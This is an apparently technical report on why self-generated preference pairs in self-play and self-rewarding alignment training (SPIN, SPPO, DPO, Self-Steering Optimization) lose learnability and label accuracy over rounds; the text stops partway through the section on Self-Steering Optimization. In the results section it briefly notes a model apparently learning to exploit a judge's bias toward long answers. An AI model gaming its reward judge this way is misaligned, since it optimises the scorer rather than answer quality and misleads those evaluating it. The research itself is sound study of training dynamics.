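# Why self-generated preference pairs lose learnability and label accuracy over repeated rounds of alignment training

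## How a model is trained on preference pairs it generates itself

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, which alone does not make it a good assistant. Alignment training then shifts the model towards the answers people want. In one common form, a person, or a program standing in for one, compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training then makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. Because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, several research groups since early 2024 have let the model write the answers itself over repeated rounds, with little or no human labelling after the start. The first rounds usually help a good deal, but later ones tend to help less, and some do harm.

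The *policy* is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy picks an action in a given situation; here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). The *judge* ranks the responses, and can be a reward model (a network that scores responses), another language model, or the policy itself. The *reference model* is a frozen model used during training to measure how far the policy has moved. A *round* is one pass of generating responses, labelling them, selecting pairs and training on them. *Self-play-style alignment* means training in rounds on pairs in which at least one response comes from the current policy or an earlier version of it.

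### One round on one prompt

One example is a question in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton.

At the start of the round, the policy answers this question several times. It draws each word at random from its learned probabilities, so the answers differ. In one answer it might state flatly that 55% of commuters drive. In another it might say that it has no current figures and name the bus as the traditional favourite. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) samples four answers per prompt.

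Next, the judge scores the answers. In Yuan and colleagues' setup, the policy is also the judge. It receives the question, one answer and a five-point rubric, then writes a brief justification followed by a score. Because scores vary between attempts, the researchers average three judgements of each answer. Suppose the four Southampton answers average 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response, and the other two are discarded. If the highest and lowest scores had been equal, the prompt would have produced no pair.

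The difference between the two scores, 2.3 points in this example, is the *margin*. It is an imperfect estimate of the *quality gap*, the true difference in quality between the two responses, which nobody observes directly. If the judge had given the made-up percentages extra points for expertise, the margin might have been just as large with the labels reversed.

Training then updates the policy on all the pairs together, and the updated policy generates the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues used 3,964 pairs in their first preference round.

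### What the DPO loss does with a pair

Most of these loops train with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The older route had two stages: fit a reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. DPO pursues the same objective with a single loss computed directly on the pairs. Take one prompt with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives to a response $y$, and $q(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss is then

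$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The logarithm of the ratio of $p$ to $q$ is zero where the two models agree and positive where training has made the response more probable. Multiplying this logarithm by the constant $\beta$ gives the implicit reward $r(y)$. The loss subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference into the predicted probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it falls as the probability rises. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to make the loss small.

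At the start of a round, the policy and the reference model are often the same model, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the cautious bus answer by 5 and lowers that of the answer with invented percentages by 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the difference in reward is 1, the predicted probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

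The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters, is the product of $\beta$, a weight and a direction. Moving the parameters in this direction raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight is the predicted probability that the rejected response is preferred, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 after the shift above. It falls toward zero as the policy learns to order a pair as labelled, and it is larger for pairs that the policy orders the other way.

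This formula uses only the order of the judge's scores, not their values. A pair with a margin of 2.3 therefore enters training with the same initial weight as a pair with a margin of 0.1 or a pair whose labels are reversed.

Several loops also start each round by setting the reference model to the current policy. SPIN (Chen et al.) does this, as does the formal model of self-rewarding training in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026). Every pair therefore starts the round with a weight of one half, and no term in the loss ties the policy to the model from before the first round.

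### Where the two responses come from

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, takes the chosen response from an existing dataset of good answers and the rejected response from the current policy. It needs no judge because it assumes that the dataset's answer is better. For the Southampton question, the dataset's answer disclaims current data and names buses. Before the first round, the policy gave the invented-looking percentages. After one round, it also disclaimed the latest statistics and described the city's public transport without figures, which made its response much closer to the chosen answer, which had not changed.

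The benchmark scores followed the same course. The average over six standard tests rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and later gains approached zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training stops changing the policy only when its answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, so the dataset limits how far the policy can improve. They call the dataset's answers human, but those in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.

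Self-rewarding training has no such fixed point, because the current policy both generates the responses and ranks them. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers, then trained it with two rounds of DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after the first round and 20.44% after the second. The model also became better at judging, although the researchers expected this improvement to level off in practice. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes the risk that the feedback stops improving when the judge does.

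In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), both responses again come from the policy, but an outside model ranks them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sample five answers per prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates for every two answers how likely the first is to beat the second. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form the pair. SPPO also replaces the DPO loss with a squared loss that uses the estimated win rate. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and the further its win rate rises above half, the more probability it should gain. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, point out that over several rounds the policy can drift far from the model it started as, and that a small judge such as PairRM may be inaccurate on the unfamiliar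 answers it must then compare.

The fourth source is a pair of contrasting instructions, or *contrastive principles*. The policy answers each prompt twice, once under an instruction to answer well and once under an instruction to answer badly. *Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about accuracy, in which the policy is told to use verified facts from credible sources for the good answer and to include errors and outdated information in the bad one. The policy might give the careful answer about Southampton's buses under the first instruction and claim that most commuters arrive by tram under the second. Training then uses both answers with the original question, without the instructions. As in SPIN, the label comes from how the pair was made, so it is right only if the policy's answer was actually worse under the bad instruction.

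### Learnability and signal accuracy

*Signal accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is the better one. Xiang and colleagues estimated it by showing GPT-4 the pairs for 200 training prompts, each pair in both orders because language models can favour an answer for its position. GPT-4's mistakes therefore affect the estimate. A judge that guessed at random would score 50%. If every pair had an equally strong effect on training and wrong labels cancelled right ones, an accuracy of 80% would leave 60% of the full effect in the right direction, and an accuracy of 60% would leave 20%.

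*Learnability* is how much training on a pair can move the policy in the direction the label indicates. It doesn't measure whether that direction is correct, so a badly mislabelled pair can be highly learnable.

Researchers have measured learnability in three ways. Xiang and colleagues measure how *on-policy* the training data is, meaning how likely the current policy is to produce it, by averaging the probability the policy gives to the chosen and rejected responses. Their reasoning mainly concerns the rejected response. If the policy would almost never generate the claim that Southampton commutes by tram, making that claim even less likely barely changes its output. This hardly matters early in training, because good answers are also improbable and the policy can learn by moving towards them. Once the policy produces good answers most of the time, most of what it has left to learn is in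 the mistakes it still makes, and artificial mistakes are a poor substitute for these.

Rounds of DPO on fresh samples do well by this measure, so the survey classes iterative DPO as an on-policy method. However, Wu and colleagues call their version "semi-online" because it collects all its answers at the start of a round, and the policy has changed by the end.

The second measure is the size of the gradient. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, show that the directional part of the DPO gradient shrinks towards zero as the policy's internal representations of the two responses converge. The policy can therefore learn nothing from two nearly identical answers, even when both are perfectly on-policy, because the update that raises the probability of one cancels the update that lowers the probability of the other. Conversely, the tram answer may produce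 a sizeable gradient but barely change the policy's usual answers.

A third group of researchers studies how much new information a whole round of data contains. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity learnable information gain and estimates it by checking how badly a small model fitted to the previous round's data predicts the new data. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the early plateau of many self-play loops to rounds that add data without adding learnable information.

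Of the three measures, the gradient comes closest to the definition above. From here on, "learnability" alone refers to the gradient, provided that the gradient affects answers the policy would actually give. Where an experiment tracked response probability or new information, this report refers to that measure by name.

### The problem over several rounds

In October 2024, Xiang and colleagues wrote that as this loop repeats and the policy improves, it becomes harder to generate two responses that differ enough in quality. The labels then become less accurate, and the alignment process can collapse. Their remedy, Self-Steering Optimization, trains a separate generator to produce pairs that still differ enough in quality but stay close to what the policy would generate.

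The figures below illustrate the range of results by round. They are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measure how often a judge prefers a model's responses to a fixed baseline's, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. IPO is a method related to DPO that uses a squared loss.

| Loop and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, PairRM as judge, Mistral 7B (Wu and colleagues) | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
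| IPO, PairRM as judge, Mistral 7B (Wu and colleagues) | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO, PairRM as judge, Mistral 7B (Wu and colleagues) | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Contrastive principles with IPO, Llama 3 8B (Xiang and colleagues) | 13.3% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 15.2% |

The run in the last row collapsed. By the third round it had lost nearly all its gain, and its average answer was more than five times as long as at the start. The first three rows share a judge and a starting model but differ in the loss, so self-generated data does not always cause a decline. Even SPPO's score on a separate set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell between the second and third rounds, though only from 66.75 to 66.40. None of these scores measures learnability or signal accuracy directly, and other factors can lower them. For instance, Wu and colleagues suspect that the IPO-trained model had learned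 to exploit PairRM's bias toward long answers.

Three rounds is also a short run. The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues followed R-Zero, a related system in which one model invents mathematics problems and another learns to solve them, for fifteen rounds. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4 and had declined by round 15. The self-rewarding experiment stopped after two rounds of preference training and the SPPO experiment after three. AlpacaEval win rates were still rising in both, so it is unclear whether they would have peaked later.

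## Why the pairs teach less as the policy improves

When a benchmark score levels off, the pairs may have stopped moving the policy, or they may be moving it in a useless direction. The gradient of the loss helps distinguish these cases. It is the product of two factors, and at the start of a round, only one of them depends on the content of the two responses.

### The weight and the direction

Write $\hat r = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ for the difference between the two implicit rewards, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\hat r)$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so by the chain rule the slope of the loss with respect to $\hat r$ is $-(1-\sigma(\hat r))$. The reference model is frozen, which means that its probabilities drop out when we differentiate with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. Only the policy's own log-probabilities remain:

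$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{loss} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log p(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log p(y_l)\big)}_{\text{direction}}$$

Training steps against the gradient, so the minus sign becomes a push along the direction term.

In a loop that resets the reference model each round, every pair starts the round with $\hat r$ at zero and a weight of exactly 1/2, whether its two responses are near-duplicates or an excellent answer and nonsense. Since $\beta$ is also the same for every pair, any early difference in how strongly two pairs update the policy must come from the direction term. The weights diverge during the round, and the next reset returns them all to 1/2.

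The weight can also shrink towards zero in a loop that keeps its old reference model. Suppose that after several rounds the policy favours the chosen response in a new pair by 30 more units of log-probability than the original model did. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\hat r$ is 3 and the weight is about 0.05, a tenth of its value just after the reference model is reset. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), on models that read images as well as text, gives this shrinking weight as a reason to update the reference model between stages.

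In their analysis of self-rewarding loops, Wang and colleagues treat an $\hat r$ near zero as one sign that the pairs are growing alike, but the reset alone brings $\hat r$ near zero, whatever the pairs contain. Their remedy is to take rejected answers from the initial model. They credit it with keeping $\hat r$ large and positive, but that makes the weight smaller. Their argument about the direction is stronger.

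### A bound on the direction

Inside the network, each response has an internal representation, a long vector of numbers. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. The theorem of Wang and colleagues is

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log p(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log p(y_l)\big\| \;\le\; C \cdot \|h_w - h_l\|$$

The left side is the length of the direction term. The right side is the distance between the two representations, multiplied by a finite number $C$ that depends on the pair. If the representations converge while $C$ stays moderate, the direction term shrinks towards zero, and the weight cannot offset the shrinkage because it never exceeds 1.

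The proof first assumes a one-to-one map between texts and vectors, so that the gradient of a text's log-probability equals the gradient of its vector's log-probability. It then treats this gradient as a smooth function of the vector. Between $h_l$ and $h_w$, the gradient can change by at most $C$ times the distance between them, where $C$ is its steepest rate of change along the straight line joining them.

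The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gradient. Distant representations allow a large gradient but do not guarantee one, and if the bound is loose, a moderate fall in distance might not reduce the gradient at all. The theorem also sets no common limit on $C$ across pairs or rounds, so if the distance halves while $C$ doubles, the bound does not change.

The one-to-one map is harder to defend. Texts are discrete and cannot fill a continuous space of vectors, but the proof uses a formula that requires a derivative with respect to the text. The parameters being trained also compute the representations, so the vector for a given text changes during training and the two gradients in the first step may not be equal. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't prove that real language models behave this way.

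Two nearly identical answers can still produce a large gradient at the word where they differ. Suppose two answers about Southampton are the same except that one names the bus and the other the tram. A language model's log-probability for a text is a sum over its words, each predicted from the words before it, so the terms before the differing word cancel when one answer's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. At the differing word, the network gives a score to each word in its vocabulary. The direction term of the gradient with respect to these scores is +1 on "bus" and −1 on "tram", however similar the answers are overall. The total gradient is probably much smaller than for two unrelated answers, but most of it falls on the differing word.

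The reverse case, in which two answers are equally good but look quite different, is worse for training. One might be a list and the other a paragraph. Their direction term may be large, but following it improves nothing. Pairs may therefore become harder to learn from as their representations get closer, and what the policy learns from them may become less useful as the quality gap shrinks.

### The measurement on Llama 3.1 8B

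Wang and colleagues measured both quantities in a self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of answering instructions and 1,871 examples of judging answers, then ran four rounds of DPO, each on new prompts. The policy generated seven answers to each prompt and, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, scored them itself with a five-point rubric.

An outside model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the chosen and rejected responses from every round with one fixed prompt, because the policy's own standards could shift as it trained. Over the four rounds, the gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold. The cosine similarity between the two responses' last-layer features, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, rose over the same rounds.

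The outside scorer rules out a change in the policy's scoring habits, but other explanations remain. The rubric stops at five points, so it can give two very good answers the same score even if one is better. The policy also assigned the labels, and reversed labels reduce the average gap even if the answers stay equally far apart. For pairs one point apart, the average gap is 0.9 when 95% of labels are right and 0.1 when 55% are. The rising similarity suggests that the answers did converge, but cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it is not quite the distance in the theorem.

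Meanwhile, the policy kept improving. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as judge, rose in every round. Wang and colleagues ran the same loop on four other models:

| Starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
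| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 19.8% | 21.7% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 26.2% | 25.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 points in successive rounds. The first two rounds brought most of the improvement, consistent with the theory, but the fourth brought more than the third. Mistral's largest gain came in its third round. On Arena-Hard, a separate set of difficult prompts, the 8B model's score rose from 6.3 to 9.4 by the third round and then fell to 8.8, a drop well within the margin of error.

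Progress therefore did not fall ninefold when the score gap did, and training did not collapse as the paper predicts. One possible reason is that most language-model training uses an optimizer from the Adam family, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If all the gradients shrink together, the steps can stay about the same size. The useful part of each step then shrinks relative to the noise from mislabelled and uninformative pairs, which can slow improvement without stopping it.

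### What seven samples can yield

The quality gap within a pair depends on how much the policy's answers vary in quality. Suppose the quality of its answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and a perfect judge picks the best and worst of seven. On average, the best lies 1.35 standard deviations above the mean and the worst lies 1.35 below it, so the gap is 2.70 standard deviations. If the standard deviation falls to a ninth of its original value, the average gap falls to 0.30 times the original standard deviation. An imperfect judge whose precision stays the same will then mislabel more of the pairs.

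Sampling more answers recovers little of this lost spread. The best and worst of 100 answers are about 5.0 standard deviations apart, but after the ninefold narrowing that gap is only 0.56 of an original standard deviation. Even 1,000 answers would widen it only to 0.72.

The gap does not depend on the mean, so it would stay at 2.70 if every answer improved by the same amount. A better policy produces weaker pairs only if its answers also become more uniform.

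Training does not have to make the pairs less useful. The exact solution to the objective behind DPO multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If response quality is normally distributed, this update raises the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so an ideal learner could improve round after round from equally good pairs. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) contains a related proof about DPO with a reset reference model. Each ideal round brings the policy closer to the best one if each response has a hidden score and the judge's preferences exactly follow the differences between these scores.

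When quality has a ceiling, however, real differences between answers become rarer as the policy approaches it. If a question's answers are either right or wrong, a policy that is right half the time will produce at least one of each in 98% of sets of seven answers. At 90% accuracy the figure is 52%, and at 99% it is 7%. In the remaining sets, the answers are all right or all wrong, so no judge can find a real difference between them. Wang and colleagues offer another cause, citing earlier findings that reinforcement learning reduces the diversity of a model's responses. This can happen while the policy is still well below the ceiling.

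### Where the signal is supposed to vanish

Some loops lose their training signal because training has succeeded. SPIN reaches this point when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. For any two answers A and B, the pair with A chosen and B rejected is then as likely as the reverse. Both pairs begin with weight 1/2 and their gradients point in opposite directions, so the gradients cancel on average, although each may be large.

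Chen and colleagues also derive how the policy should approach this point. If each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, and the model can represent it, then

$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the dataset's distribution and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. Suppose the dataset favours the cautious Southampton answer over the invented percentages eight times as strongly as the policy does. With $\lambda$ at 2, that factor of eight falls to 2.8 after one round, 1.7 after two and 1.3 after three. The gains shrink on schedule, and nothing has gone wrong.

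When $\lambda$ is below one half, the exact update overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct. In practice, training usually stops short of the exact minimum, which limits the overshoot. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ as the policy's outputs get closer to the dataset.

SPPO's training signal vanishes at a different point, when no response wins more than half its comparisons against the policy's own answers. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no rival can beat on average. DPO still updates on individual pairs whose answers would tie, in the direction set by whichever label the judge happens to assign.

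Wu and colleagues prove that the average of SPPO's policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, assuming that the model can represent each update exactly. The remaining gap is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the final policy on its own may never settle. Preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a judge prefers short answers to cautious ones, cautious to detailed and detailed to short, the policy can shift towards each style in turn. Its pairs still provide a training signal, but its answers keep changing without getting better overall. Using the average policy would avoid this, but it requires storing every version of the model.

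### Why a weak signal can come with a decline

A zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, so it can explain a plateau but not a decline. The gradient must still have been nonzero when the run with contrastive principles dropped from 30.8% to 15.2%.

Two papers from one research group, *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), argue that training becomes unstable at SPIN's stopping point. When the policy's answer is identical to the dataset's, the SPIN loss becomes a constant, so any policy minimises it. The algebra is correct for identical texts, but open-ended answers seldom match word for word, even when their distributions do. The loss is then convex, so any move away from the matching policy raises its average, and training should pull the policy back.

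That argument relies on averages over unlimited data. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used 50,000 prompts, each with one answer from the dataset and one from the current policy. In a finite sample, the opposing pairs cancel only roughly, and a model with seven billion parameters can fit the accidental differences that remain. Further training then teaches it to distinguish two particular sets of texts, which doesn't necessarily improve its answers.

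Wang and colleagues' results fit such a decline but do not establish its cause. SPIN's average over ten tests started at 38.56 and was 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 after successive rounds. Although the average changed little between the third and fifth rounds, the score for following precise instructions rose from 14.46 to 22.88, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 57.74 to 53.59. The policy was still learning something from the pairs, apparently at the expense of performance on other tests.

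One of their comparisons suggests that the constant loss doesn't fully explain the decline. They trained a variant that compared the same two kinds of answer but had no reference model. Its loss also becomes constant when the two answers are identical, yet its average score rose from 41.63 in the third round to 41.79 in the fifth. If converging answers were enough to cause the decline, this variant should have declined too.

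A second source of harm is that the DPO and SPIN losses depend only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making both responses less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further. *IRIS* (2026) documents this in the first round of SPIN on a 7B model. The gap between the rewards widened, but the reward of the dataset's answers fell, so the policy became less likely to write them than before the round. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the pair contains no information about their quality.

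Researchers call a fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*, and several of them link it to similarity between the two responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), the measure of similarity is the CHES score, short for centered hidden embedding similarity. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the network's hidden vectors over the words of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

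$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. Roughly, it measures how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one, while the second term measures how much training on the chosen response raises its probability. High scores are associated with displacement. The sums are not adjusted for length, so a pair can score especially high when its rejected response is long and resembles the chosen one.

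The effect also appears in ordinary DPO training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen responses fell across a whole test set, and identifies similarity between the chosen and rejected responses as an important cause. Interactions between pairs add to the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with little effect on unrelated text. With many pairs, the gradient from one pair affected related responses in others, and the researchers suggest that this spillover can cause displacement. For example, a rejected bus answer on one prompt may resemble a chosen bus answer on another, so lowering the probability of the first could also lower that of the second.

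Besides weakening the signal, converging responses may therefore make what remains of it more likely to lower the probability of both answers. This effect may worsen over successive rounds of self-rewarding training, but that is an inference from these results. SPPO's loss offers some protection because it gives each response its own target. Lowering both probabilities does not satisfy the loss, since the winner's should rise while the loser's falls.

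### What the convergence guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* presents a more hopeful theory, in which repeated rounds rescue a model that a single round could not. It analyses a simplified loop in which the policy samples two answers to each of $n$ prompts. Each answer's reward is the log-probability the policy assigns it, with no rubric or written judgement, so answers that are already more probable get higher rewards.

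The key quantity is $\kappa$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If the policy always gives its favourite answer a probability of 1%, $\kappa$ is 100, and if it is certain of every answer, $\kappa$ is 1. The paper first proves that one round can fail badly when $\kappa$ starts high. For the hardest problems, the failure rate of any such method is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the starting value. After $T$ rounds, the guarantee is

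$$\Pr\big[p_T(y^*) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{F + S_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where } F = c^{-1/2} \text{ and } S_T = \Big(\kappa_0\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{1-T}\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here $y^*$ is the final policy's most probable answer to a random prompt, and the left side is the chance that its probability is below $1-\delta$. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The starting model affects only $S_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The other term, $F$, remains after any number of rounds, but using more prompts per round reduces its contribution.

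The theorem needs four assumptions. The class of models under study must contain the ideal solution. The policy must give its most likely answer a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt in every round. That answer's log-probability must also exceed the second most likely answer's by at least $\gamma$, and the regularization parameter must be at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The second assumption is hard to meet for long answers. If a policy gives its preferred word a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With $c$ at that value and 4,000 prompts, each extra round divides the starting model's term by only 1.15. The other term, multiplied by $1/\sqrt{n}$, is about 3 before division by $\gamma$ and $\delta$. Ignoring the omitted constants, the upper limit is therefore 3 or more, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed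 1. The guarantee is more informative for short answers, where the policy's favourite answer can have a substantial probability.

The theorem also does not address whether the favourite answer is right. Success means that the policy has become confident and consistent, and the paper states that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. If the initial policy's favourite answer about Southampton contains the invented percentages, a policy that almost always repeats them is a success under the theorem. The theorem does not apply directly to Yuan and colleagues' loop, in which the policy judges with a rubric and can give a low score to an answer it was likely to write.

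The convergence guaranteed by the theorem also reduces the number of usable pairs. Once a policy gives its most likely answer a probability of 90%, seven samples are all identical 48% of the time. At 99%, they are identical 93% of the time, so there is usually no worse answer to reject.

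## Generating responses that differ in quality but stay within the policy's reach

Once a policy's samples all look alike, drawing more of them adds little. Researchers have instead obtained worse answers by instructing the policy to write badly or by sampling from an older version of it. Either method can widen the quality gap within a pair, which makes the preference label more likely to be right. However, the current policy may be very unlikely to give such answers to the original prompt, which would make them less useful as rejected examples.

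Under the normal distribution from the previous section, the worst of seven ordinary samples lies on average 1.35 standard deviations below the policy's mean quality. If training stopped the policy from writing anything that bad or worse, the mean would rise by 0.18 standard deviations. If an instruction to write badly produced an answer four standard deviations below the mean, almost any judge would correctly label a pair containing that answer. Without the instruction, however, the policy writes something that bad only about once in 30,000 answers, so eliminating all such answers would raise the mean by about 0.0001 standard deviations.

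### Lowering the probability of an unlikely answer

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied two ingredients that self-play-style loops combine: sampling from the current policy and the *negative gradient*, their term for an update that lowers the probability of a response. Their experiments covered toy problems, artificial tasks such as writing the shortest possible answer, and real preference data. Each ingredient helped when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. When those answers were already common, the methods they compared performed about equally well. In the artificial tasks, DPO on fresh samples also learned faster and ended up better than DPO on a fixed dataset.

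The policy generated both responses in that version of DPO, so the comparison does not show whether the chosen or the rejected one needs to be on-policy. Another of their results supports using pairs whose responses differ clearly. DPO lowered the probability of both responses with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, where a GPT-4 answer may be paired with one from GPT-3.5, it raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the more distinct answers in UltraFeedback, although the two experiments also used different models.

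Later research explains how an unlikely rejected response can be harmful as well as uninformative. After the two answers diverge, the policy predicts each further word of the rejected answer in a context that never occurs in the chosen one, so the upward push on the chosen answer doesn't directly cancel the downward push there. Suppose that at one such position the policy gives "bus" a probability of 60%, "car" 30%, "train" 9.9% and "tram" 0.1%, and the next word in the rejected answer is "tram". The gradient lowers the score of "tram" and raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability. A step of size one takes "bus" from 60% to 68%, "car" from 30% to 25% and "train" from 9.9% to 6.8%, while "tram" loses less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all the change is a shift towards "bus", which was already the most likely word and which the pair did not concern.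 If the rejected word had been "car", the same step would have cut its probability from 30% to 11%.

Researchers call this concentration on already likely outputs the *squeezing effect*. The DPO loss does not discourage it, because the loss depends on log probabilities. Cutting a rejected response's probability from 0.1% to 0.01% changes the loss as much as cutting it from 50% to 5%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can dominate training for this reason.

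*3D-Properties* (2024) uses a small simulation to compare the possible combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses in a preference pair. Simulated on-policy responses start with a probability of 0.12, and off-policy ones with 0.02. The side effects were mildest when both responses were on-policy. In that case, the best response's probability peaked at about 0.6, and little probability shifted to responses absent from training. A rejected response that starts with a higher probability also takes longer to become negligible, which delays the harmful phase.

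The effect is large in a real, though small, language model. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia 410M on 5,000 fixed pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses by 26.4, as intended, but also lowered that of the chosen responses by 11.9 and that of unrelated ones by 27.6. Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate,

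$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to the response's tokens, the words and word fragments it is made of. At $s = 0.15$ the gate is 0.92 and training proceeds almost normally. At $s = 0.05$ it is 0.08, and the push on the rejected response nearly disappears. With the gate, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by 1.2 and that of unrelated ones fell by only 1.4.

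These models trained for five or six epochs on the same pairs, whereas a round of self-rewarding often makes a single pass. One short round may never push a rejected response far enough for the gate to matter, but many rounds against the same kind of rejected response might.

A different remedy, from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This raises the probability of the rejected responses, and the probability of other responses then falls more slowly during DPO. When Mouiche and Bahi compared this with plain DPO, unrelated responses fell less (by 20.3), but chosen responses fell slightly more (by 12.2).

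How much this affects answer quality is less certain. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines the two halves of the DPO loss separately and finds that lowering the probability of rejected responses has an ambiguous effect on win rates. There is therefore good evidence that the on-policy argument describes where probability goes, but weaker evidence that it predicts benchmark scores.

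### How Self-Steering Optimization keeps the responses apart

Self-Steering Optimization (SSO) builds on the contrastive principles described earlier. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote a good and a bad principle for each of seven features, including accuracy, safety, logicality and engagement. For each prompt, the policy lists the most relevant features, and the program picks one at random.

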